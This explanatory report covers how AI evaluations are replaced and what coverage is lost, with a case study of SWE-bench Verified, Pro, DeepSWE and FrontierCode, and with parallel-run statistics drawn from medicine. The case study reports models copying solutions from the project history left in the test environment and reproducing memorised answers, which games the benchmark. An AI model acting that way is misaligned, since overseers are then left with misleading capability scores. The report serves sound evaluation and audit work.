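# Replacing an Established AI Evaluation with a New Test, and Finding What the New Test Misses

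## What is an AI evaluation for, and what can be lost when it is replaced?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result someone relies on. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators have begun to require them. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmarks stop being useful, sometimes within a year or two, and newer tests replace them. By then people usually rely on the old test for several purposes, and the new one may serve only some of them.

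There is little guidance on how to replace an evaluation. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) divides the life of a benchmark into five stages and sets scoring criteria for every stage except retirement. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing a systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act hardly explains what such an evaluation should contain. The American standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

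### From tasks to a decision

An AI evaluation is designed to measure an ability, tendency or risk, such as skill at finding software flaws or willingness to help with fraud. The thing being measured is called a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so designers choose tasks that stand in for it, such as exam questions, bugs to repair, games or conversations with a simulated customer.

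The model then attempts those tasks through a harness, which is the software, tools and settings around it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) counts among its parts the standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call, the way their output returns to it, and the way the software trims a conversation that has grown too long. These parts can change a score substantially. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that the same model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the direction of a harness effect changes with the model, so no fixed correction can be applied.

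A program, a human expert, or another language model following a written rubric can then score the answer. Someone must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in five tries scores 100% if any success counts, but 20% if the score is the average.

An evaluation produces a result, ideally with a margin of error, but the margin is often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

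The last part is the decision rule, which states what action follows from a result, such as a pass mark for release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to settle which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it, because the answer affects every other design choice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, has a field for the same information, including which outcomes would trigger which action. The decision rule is easy to overlook when replacing a test because it is often written in a company policy or a regulation, not in the test's own files.

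### Ranking, trend, decision

People use evaluation results to rank systems, follow trends over time, and decide on release or safeguards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers use the same number for all these purposes, but that only its use for deployment decisions is well defined, because organisations deploy a model together with its harness. Its evidence on rankings comes from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other under one harness, while changing the harness moved a single model's score by 9.5 points.

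The requirements for a test depend on its use. A ranking needs tasks that separate the best systems and equal conditions for all of them. A trend needs a test that stays the same for years, or at least shares enough tasks with its predecessor to connect the two series of results. A release decision needs precision near the pass mark and often attention to rare, severe failures. For risk assessment, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) suggests using worst-case statistics instead of the average. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that such priorities often conflict: evaluations for choosing between models favour standardisation, whereas evaluations for deployment favour conservatism.

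A new test can therefore serve one use and fail another. Harder questions separate the leading systems' scores again, but they interrupt the trend in scores and make the old pass mark meaningless. Rotating the questions keeps them out of training data, but Ulurmak and Kurban warn that it makes comparison over time harder unless the maintainers keep a stable common set.

Developers can still use a test to detect problems after it has stopped being useful for ranking models. El Filali and Bedar describe a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, after a change in its training data. Leading models mastered MMLU long ago, so the absolute score hardly matters, but the drop shows the builders that something broke. A developer who adopts a new test for its rankings can therefore keep the old one to catch such problems.

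### Why tests get replaced, and with what

Four problems account for most replacements.

- Saturation: the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.
- Contamination: test questions or answers have entered a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory.
- Faulty scoring: the answer key is wrong, or the grading program rejects good answers and accepts bad ones.
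- An outdated task: the test measures something that no longer resembles what people use the systems for, such as isolated exam questions for a system that now works through long jobs with tools.

Researchers have tried hardest to quantify saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more).

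That count depends heavily on one choice. The standard error depends on the number of questions, and the researchers replaced that number with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is about 0.95 (very high) with the square root, 20, and about 0.38 (moderate) with all 400. When the researchers used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the order from least to most saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

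The index alone also doesn't show whether the leading models have bunched together near the top of the scale or far below it. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching far below the top "stagnation", and a better generation of models may end it. Even true saturation can be good news, because on a valid test it may mean that the systems have mastered the task.

Replacements for an old test vary widely, and so does the risk of losing something. The mildest kind corrects the tasks but keeps the construct and the method the same. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left a set of 338. Even this kind of replacement can lose coverage if the maintainers delete faulty tasks instead of repairing them, because the test's coverage of a topic may depend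 on the few tasks they delete.

A harder successor keeps the general format of the old test but raises the difficulty. MMLU-Pro, for example, followed MMLU with more challenging questions and controls on the order of the answers. Such successors tend to drop the easy questions, so evaluators lose evidence that a system still does simple things reliably.

Changing the method of measurement has a larger effect. An organisation might replace a fixed list of harmful requests with red teaming, in which testers search for any input that makes the system misbehave. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that a benchmark samples from a declared range of cases and supports repeatable comparison, while open-ended red teaming is better at discovering failures but cannot show how common they are without a sampling model. Changing the harness also changes the method, even when the tasks and the name of the test stay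 the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and compacted long conversations. If scores from before and after such a change were plotted on one line, the effect of the new harness would look like a leap in the model's ability.

Changing the judge can change an evaluation's verdicts even when the tasks and answers stay the same, so comparing the old and new task lists would not reveal the problem. Today, the new judge is usually a language model that replaces human graders. Model judges tend to favour answers in certain positions, answers of a certain length, tidy formatting, and output that resembles their own. Ulurmak and Kurban single out formatting as a danger in safety tests, because refusals are often formatted differently from compliant answers and the judge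 may react to that difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

AI researchers now routinely replace evaluations, a pattern Ulurmak and Kurban call serial replacement. Their examples are MMLU-Pro, which replaced MMLU; LiveBench, which uses recent questions and objectively scored answers; and Humanity's Last Exam, which uses deliberately difficult questions from experts. They stress that these tests have different goals and do not fit on a single scale of difficulty. They decline to estimate how long a test remains useful, because that would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated histories of scores, and error margins. They also leave open whether the useful lifetimes of tests are getting shorter.

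El Filali and Bedar are less cautious and write that a cycle that once took years now takes months. The systematic evidence is inconclusive. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing young and old tests at a single date is in any case a poor guide to how long each will last.

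### Three senses of coverage

Replacing an evaluation can reduce coverage, the range of tasks, failures and decisions for which a test supplies evidence. The term refers to three separate things.

Content coverage concerns what the tasks are about. Measurement theorists call this content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether the tasks represent all important aspects of the thing being measured. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that a test that falls short typically includes only the part that is easy to measure. An assessor can judge content coverage by comparing the tasks with a description of what the test is meant to measure.

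Detection coverage is the set of real failures a test would catch. The closest established idea is predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast performance in actual use. But a test can forecast average performance very well and still miss a rare failure that causes most of the harm. Someone has to run the test on systems that have the failure to find this out, because reading the tasks will not reveal it.

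Decision coverage concerns which decisions depend on the result. A company may have a rule that bases a release, a staffing level or an access limit on the old score, and the new test may not produce a number to which that rule can be applied.

A hypothetical bank has a chatbot that must never reveal one customer's account details to another. The old test consists of 200 conversations covering six kinds of request. In each, a tester makes twelve requests and keeps pressing after every refusal, and staff read the transcripts. The new test has 3,000 single messages covering twenty kinds of request, and software grades the replies. Judged by the content it covers, the new test is plainly better.

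Now the bank updates the chatbot, and the new version refuses almost any single request but gives in to people who persist. It fails on only 3 of the new test's 3,000 messages, or 0.1%, so it passes. On the old test, it would have given in during 30 of the 200 conversations, or 15%. The new test covers fourteen more kinds of request but misses this failure, which matters most. Nobody could have worked out the 15% rate from the new score. If each of twelve requests in a conversation carried an independent 0.1% risk, only about 1.2% of conversations would end in a leak.

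Suppose the bank also lets the chatbot work at night without a human supervisor only if it gives in during fewer than 2% of conversations. After the switch, no test measures that percentage. A busy manager may well use the 0.1% figure instead, see that it is below 2%, and approve the night shift.

### Why a gap matters more in a safety test

Gaps do damage rankings, especially when a buyer chooses a product by its rank. But people with a stake in a ranking will look for errors. OpenAI was surprised by how badly one of its models had scored on ARC-AGI-3, and it went through the harness until it found the two settings. A developer whose model does unexpectedly well on a safety test has much less reason to look for errors.

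A test's results don't show what the test leaves out. A test with no persistent customers will record no failures with them, whether or not the system is safe. Ulurmak and Kurban make the point that, in tests where an attacker tries to get around a model's safeguards, a low success rate under one set of prompts or one judge does not certify that the system is robust in general. The omission can also cover most of a subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, finds that recent commercial releases often report only one bias benchmark, accuracy on the BBQ test, and that this leaves a significant gap. A reader of such a release sees a figure under "bias" and nothing to indicate that anything is missing.

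Tests for dangerous abilities can also make a system look safer than it is, because a low score counts as a pass, and a clumsy harness, a confusing prompt or a model's refusal to attempt the task all lower the score. If the two ARC-AGI-3 scores had come from a test of a hazardous skill, with extra safeguards required above 80%, the choice of harness alone would have decided whether the safeguards applied. So when a new safety test finds fewer problems than the old one did, the score cannot show whether the system has improved or the new test is missing problems.

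## What happened when SWE-bench Verified was replaced by SWE-bench Pro?

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of whether a model can repair real software, and to report SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Public data is enough to reconstruct most of what went wrong, and some checks that take fairly little work would have caught much of it before anyone switched.

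### How hidden tests decide a pass

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of a problem report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It must then write a patch, or change to the code, that solves the problem.

The model's patch succeeds if it passes all the tests, which the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass before and after the real fix, and catch patches that break something else.

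But the project's programmers wrote those tests to go with their own fix. One report was about a software library ignoring a setting called "copy". The programmers had decided to retire the setting. Their test required a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to discard it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had mostly removed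 impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The clean-up left a smaller share of long tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, but only 45 of the 500 tasks in Verified (9%) would take over an hour, even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen the public code in training. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, it still used the test as one of several measures of how far its models could act on their own.

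### The audit of February 2026

The best score on Verified rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or flaws in the test caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one.

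They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One test tried to load a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One such task came from a fix for three separate problems, but its description covered only one. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

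The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI had reviewed Verified earlier and described its error rate as relatively low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the rate at 5–10%.

But some models were passing tasks they should not have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

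OpenAI therefore tested for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to try to get the same details from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One judge model rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions. All three companies' models reproduced the reference solution or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, so nobody can calculate how much of a model's score is due to memorization.

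The audit of the 138 tasks was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad patches, because such tests produce passes and OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 tended to fail. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review patches that the automatic grader had passed. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four would have rejected many of the patches. Not every rejection is a grading error, since a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style, but a pass on Verified was still weaker evidence of a good patch than it seemed.

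### What Pro offered, and what OpenAI checked

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) presented it as a harder and more realistic test, with tasks that might take a professional hours or days.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 |
| Software projects | 12, all open source | 41, including 18 private ones from start-ups |
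| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript |
| Average reference solution | about 17 lines (METR's sample) | about 107 lines across four files |
| Vague task descriptions | removed | rewritten by experts |

Pro has a public set of 731 tasks from 11 projects, a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 others, and a commercial set of 276 tasks from the start-ups' private code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the open-source projects all use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage companies from training models on the code.

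When Scale ran the first models on the public set, GPT-5 scored highest at 23.3%, whereas leading models scored above 70% on Verified. Scale took the drop as a sign that the new benchmark was harder and more realistic. That may be partly right, but tests that reject correct answers also lower scores, and the cause can't be determined from a low score alone.

OpenAI based its February recommendation on a contamination probe, which found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified. No model could reproduce a complete reference solution to a Pro task from memory. A review had just discredited Verified's hidden tests, but OpenAI reported no similar review of Pro's, even though Scale had also built Pro's tasks from old code changes and the tests that came with them.

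Deng and colleagues state that Scale had people verify every task and confirm that the hidden tests were relevant and gave the same result each time. Such a test can still reject a correct solution that its author didn't think of. Scale tried to prevent this by giving the model a written list of requirements for each task. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a review on the forum LessWrong, found that these lists often went far beyond what the tests checked, and urged readers not to switch to Pro.

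Other organisations also adopted Pro, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit that reports Pro scores on its public dashboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS validated its harness by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. This was a sensible check of the harness, but it could not reveal faulty tasks because both organisations used the same task set.

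### The audit of July 2026

The best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain only part of that rise. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists later runs with no cap on cost and up to 250 turns per task, in which GPT-5 scored 36.3%. That is 13 points above the same model's launch score, a gain equal to nearly a quarter of the whole rise.

OpenAI then audited the 731 tasks in the public set and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the flagged tasks and found 249 to be broken (34.1% of the public set).

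The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, tests lenient enough to pass incomplete work, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The Decoder reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, a figure that refers to the kind of fault. They agreed more closely on whether a task was broken at all, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. The totals could well be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag were not reviewed more closely.

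OpenAI retracted its recommendation and did not name a successor. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### How models passed broken tasks

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. The agent-assisted review left only 531 tasks it had not judged broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' review left 482, which raises the minimum to 105. The true numbers are higher if the model failed any of the sound tasks. This calculation assumes that the score covers all 731 tasks, but developers sometimes leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's score on Verified covered only 477 of the 500 tasks.

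There don't seem to be enough tasks with lenient tests to explain all the faulty tasks the model passed. The agents judged tests too lenient in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. Lenient tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the model passed every one of these, it must also have passed other tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass, at least 26 (56 − 30) by the agents' figures or 36 (105 − 69) by the engineers'. These numbers are rough because one task can have several faults.

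A model can pass such a task honestly by guessing the unstated requirement from the project's conventions. It can also pass by remembering the original fix from training or finding it during the test.

Datacurve, a start-up with a competing benchmark, found that some models looked up the answers to Pro's tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Pro's test environment contained the project's full history, including the later change that solved the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Google's models did it about 1% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The leak therefore distorted the ranking as well as raising scores.

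Datacurve also drew 30 of Pro's tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on them three times each, and had a language model judge the patches. Based on its verdicts, Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted bad ones 8.5% of the time. These rates need independent confirmation because the judge was a model and Datacurve had a product to promote, but they are broadly in line with OpenAI's later audit.

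Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them can't be relied on to cancel out. Lenient tests and leaked answers help some models more than others, and strict tests penalise any model that finds its own solution. Overly strict tests are the more dangerous error for OpenAI's safety decisions, because they lower coding scores and a high score is a warning sign.

### The switch to DeepSWE

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, dropped Pro before OpenAI did. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company's index of coding agents started in May 2026 with three tests, including a version of Pro. In June the company replaced that test with Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that it did so because models could game Pro by copying solutions from a project's history.

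The substitution changed the ranking immediately. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, rose from 65 points to 76 with no change to the product, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. Claude Fable 5, also in Claude Code, took first place with 77. Codex had scored only 31 on the version of Pro that DeepSWE replaced. If the index was a plain average of its three tests, as it is now, the 11-point rise means that Codex scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE.

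DeepSWE has strengths Pro lacked. Its 113 tasks come from 91 projects, its reference solutions are more than five times as long as Pro's, and its test environment leaves out each project's later history. In Datacurve's own comparison, its tests gave the wrong verdict in fewer than 2% of cases. But Datacurve acknowledges that DeepSWE has relatively few tasks that require tracking down a bug, which was the main focus of the original SWE-bench. DeepSWE also has no private code, which Pro's commercial set included. In Scale's comparison, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on Pro's public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones, so private code was worth testing separately.

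### Did OpenAI drop tests that favoured its rivals?

Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that tracks reported scores, attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's own harness. If that is right, OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro while a competitor held the record. A company that chooses which tests to audit could audit only the ones it is losing, even if the faults it finds are real.

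Most of the published evidence suggests otherwise. Datacurve had reported faulty grading in Pro in May, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks models but does not sell them, removed Pro in June. GPT-5.5 led by 14 points in Datacurve's launch results for DeepSWE, yet OpenAI did not recommend DeepSWE when it abandoned Pro. OpenAI had also helped to create Verified, and it cited its own model's memory of the answers as evidence against that test. Epoch AI, which does not sell models either, now labels Verified "Flawed".

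None of this shows why OpenAI audited Pro when it did. Outsiders also cannot recheck the audit task by task, because OpenAI published its findings without the verdict for each task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes this complaint about both audits and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under that rule, anyone who publishes a score would also publish the results of manual review, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

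The second score would have been especially useful here. A deprecation notice could have listed the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected. Anyone with the old task-by-task results could then have recalculated the scores on the other 482 tasks and seen how much of the rise to 80.3% remained.

Audit trails are unlikely to worsen contamination of Pro's public set by drawing attention to the answers, because the tasks and tests were already public and a list of faulty task numbers gives away no solutions. The concern is stronger for private benchmarks, where an outside auditor might have to inspect the tasks and vouch for them. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests, and cites OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5. In it, OpenAI reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it had been vetted.

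### Which checks would have caught this earlier?

The simplest check was to look for the answer inside the test environment. Epoch AI had already done this for Verified, and deleted all project history from after the original report so that a model could not look up the human solution. Anyone who took the same precaution with Pro would have discovered the leak.

OpenAI could also have reviewed Pro's tests in February, using the method it had just applied to Verified. Even a small sample would have helped. If 30% of tasks are broken, ten random tasks will include at least one broken task 97% of the time, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. The best way to expose an overly strict test is to have an engineer write a solution from the description alone and then run the hidden tests on it. An engineer who typed one space, as the description instructed, would have failed those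 tests.

To find lenient tests, a reviewer can do the opposite and submit a deliberately incomplete patch. The patch can't be empty, because some of the hidden tests always fail on unchanged code. A language model can do a first check of test coverage across the whole benchmark. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, solution and tests for every task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. Gabor judged that the tasks rated 4 or 5 were generally fine, so human reviewers can concentrate on the rest. A second check like this can help even when a benchmark was built carefully, as Terminal-Bench 2 was, with an average of three hours of human review per task.

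Running models on both tests in parallel and reading the transcripts could have given another warning, since a model that copies its answers will score suspiciously well on the test where they are leaked. OpenAI says in its July audit that models have only recently become good enough to inspect benchmarks at this scale. That is a fair excuse for not checking all 731 tasks in February, but people could have read a few dozen without such models.

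### What has replaced Pro since July

No single test has replaced SWE-bench Pro. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In November it moved to a second version of FrontierCode with 132 tasks. Its index has therefore used four tests in about six months in the slot that Pro originally filled.

FrontierCode also changes what counts as a pass. A model earns credit for a patch that a maintainer would accept, which is the standard METR had applied to Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests still check whether the code works, but maintainers also write criteria for qualities such as style and adherence to the project's conventions. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In the version Artificial Analysis uses, a language model judges the patch against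 these criteria, and an attempt also scores zero if the model being tested looked up the published solution.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that one of its researchers reviewed every task by hand, and that the benchmark wrongly accepts bad patches 81% less often than Pro. The figure is Cognition's own, and the company sells a product that competes on this kind of benchmark. Epoch AI has so far rated FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". The tasks in the second version are not public, which should make the answers harder to memorise or copy, but an outside group would need Cognition to give it access before it could do an audit like OpenAI's.

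## What does running the old and the new test side by side show?

In a parallel run, assessors give the same AI systems both the old and the new test and compare the results system by system. This is the most direct way to learn whether the new test still detects what the old one did, but only if someone investigates the cases where the results differ. Medical researchers have well-developed methods for comparing diagnostic tests this way, and many of these methods apply to AI evaluations.

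### Setting up the comparison

The assessor should first choose systems that resemble those the new test will be used on. Some of them should behave badly, because otherwise there are no problems for either test to find. Older models and versions that a developer rejected before release are useful for this purpose.

Every system then takes both tests with the same harness, tools, settings and spending limits. The assessor uses a threshold fixed in advance to turn each result into a yes or no. A test "flags" a system if the score would trigger some action, such as blocking a release.

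Suppose a company does this with 200 versions of its models and gets these results.

| | New test flags | New test does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test flags | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Old test does not flag | 22 | 138 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The new test misses 12 of the 40 versions that the old test flagged, or 30%, even though it flags more versions overall (50 of 200). A manager who sees only the totals can't detect this loss and may well conclude that the new test is stricter and can take over. With the same totals, the tests could have anywhere from 0 to 40 flagged versions in common, so the loss could be anything from 0% to 100%.

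Statisticians usually compare paired yes-or-no results with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two tests disagree, here 12 and 22. If the tests were equally likely to flag a version, these 34 cases should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (12 − 22)² / (12 + 22), or about 2.9, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation shows that equally likely tests would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the company can't even be confident that the new test flags more versions in general.

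McNemar's test is also unsuitable for measuring coverage, because it only tests whether the totals differ. If the discordant cases had split 20 and 20, the statistic would be zero even though the new test would have missed half of what the old one flagged.

With 40 flagged versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 18% to 45%, assuming the versions are independent. But versions trained from the same base model often share faults, so the 12 cases might be one fault seen 12 times. Medical researchers have the same problem when one pair of doctors reads many scans. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* groups the cases by the pair that read them and uses a form of McNemar's test adapted to clustered data. An assessor of AI systems could group versions by base model in the same way.

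### Judging the cases where the tests disagree

A flag may be a false alarm, so someone has to examine the 12 versions that only the old test flagged. The reviewer can read the transcripts and try to reproduce each failure, preferably without knowing which test raised the flag. If all 12 are false alarms, the new test missed no real failures that the old one caught, and it is more accurate. If all 12 are real, a company that relied on the new test alone would have released 12 faulty versions.

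Reviewers can compare the accuracy of the two tests by judging the other flagged versions as well. Suppose they confirm real failures in 26 of the 28 versions that both tests flagged, 9 of the 12 that only the old test flagged, and 15 of the 22 that only the new test flagged. The old test then found 35 real failures and the new one found 41. Nobody has examined the 138 unflagged versions, so the total number of real failures is unknown, and so is each test's sensitivity (the share of real failures it finds). But the ratio of the new test's sensitivity to the old test's is 41/35, or about 1.17, because the unknown total cancels out.

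By that ratio, the new test is 17% better at finding failures, but it still misses 9 of the 35 failures (about 26%) that the old test found. The reviewers should look at what these nine have in common. If they scored just below the new test's threshold, a stricter threshold may catch them. If they scored perfectly, the new test probably never creates the conditions in which they fail, and no threshold will help.

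Some disagreement is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. *Clinical and analytical validation of MI Cancer Seek*, a study of a genetic test used to match cancer patients to drugs, describes a way to allow for this. The researchers ran the established test twice and compared the agreement between those two runs to the new test's agreement with each of them. Suppose a second run of the company's old test flags only 35 of the original 40 versions. The old test's two runs agree on 87.5% of them and the new test agrees with the first run on 70%, so chance could account for about 5 of the 12 misses but probably not for the other 7.

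### Replacement, triage or addition

A new test can replace the old one or be used alongside it. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles for a new medical test: replacement for the existing test, triage before it, and addition after it. The same 200 results have quite different consequences in each role.

| Role of the new test | Who takes which test | Versions flagged in the end | Old test's flags lost |
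|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | All 200 take the new test only | 50 | 12 |
| Triage | All 200 take the new test, and the 50 it flags go on to the old one | 28 | 12 |
| Addition | All 200 take the old test, and the 160 it does not flag go on to the new one | 62 | 0 |

Replacing a test requires the most evidence. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend giving both tests to the same patients and checking the results against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. If one test would interfere with the other, or if taking both would be too invasive, researchers may have to randomly assign each patient to one test. These problems seldom arise with AI, because an assessor can start every test with a fresh copy of the same model.

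Researchers can sometimes compare two tests without checking everyone. In one study that Bossuyt and colleagues cite, doctors compared a human papillomavirus test with the conventional smear test for cervical disease, and gave the definitive examination only to women who were positive on at least one. They could still compare the two tests this way, though they could not calculate either one's sensitivity. The company in the example would do the same by judging only the 62 flagged versions.

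Using the new test for triage saves money because only some versions then need the old test. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a short set of questions and checks, in the same way to decide which patients need an X-ray. In the example, triage would spare the company 150 runs of the old test, but it matters how many real failures never reach that test. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore suggest checking only the patients who are negative on the triage test and positive on the existing one, who correspond to the 12 versions in the example that passed the new test and failed the old one. A cheap test of single messages would be a poor triage for an expensive test with persistent customers, because a chatbot that gives in only under pressure would pass the first test and never reach the second.

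Using the new test alongside the old one catches more failures but may raise more false alarms. Doctors sometimes use an expensive scan this way, giving it only to cancer patients whose ordinary scans showed no spread. The evidence needed is also easier to gather, because the company would have to judge only the 22 versions that the new test alone flags to see whether the extra failures caught justify the extra false alarms.

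### How much loss is acceptable?

Before it sees the results, the company should decide how much loss it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that the new test meets. Medical researchers call this limit a non-inferiority margin. The breast-screening study, in which AI replaced the second of two human readers, set a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and the rate of correct all-clears. It measured both against what was known about the patients after 39 months.

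*Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* tested whether doctors could read one X-ray view of each breast instead of two, and allowed a loss of 10 points. The reason given was that a larger loss "was considered unacceptable", which restates the choice without explaining it. Two studies of the same disease used margins that differ by a factor of two. Statistics can show whether a test meets a margin, but setting the margin requires a judgement about the harm that missed cases would do.

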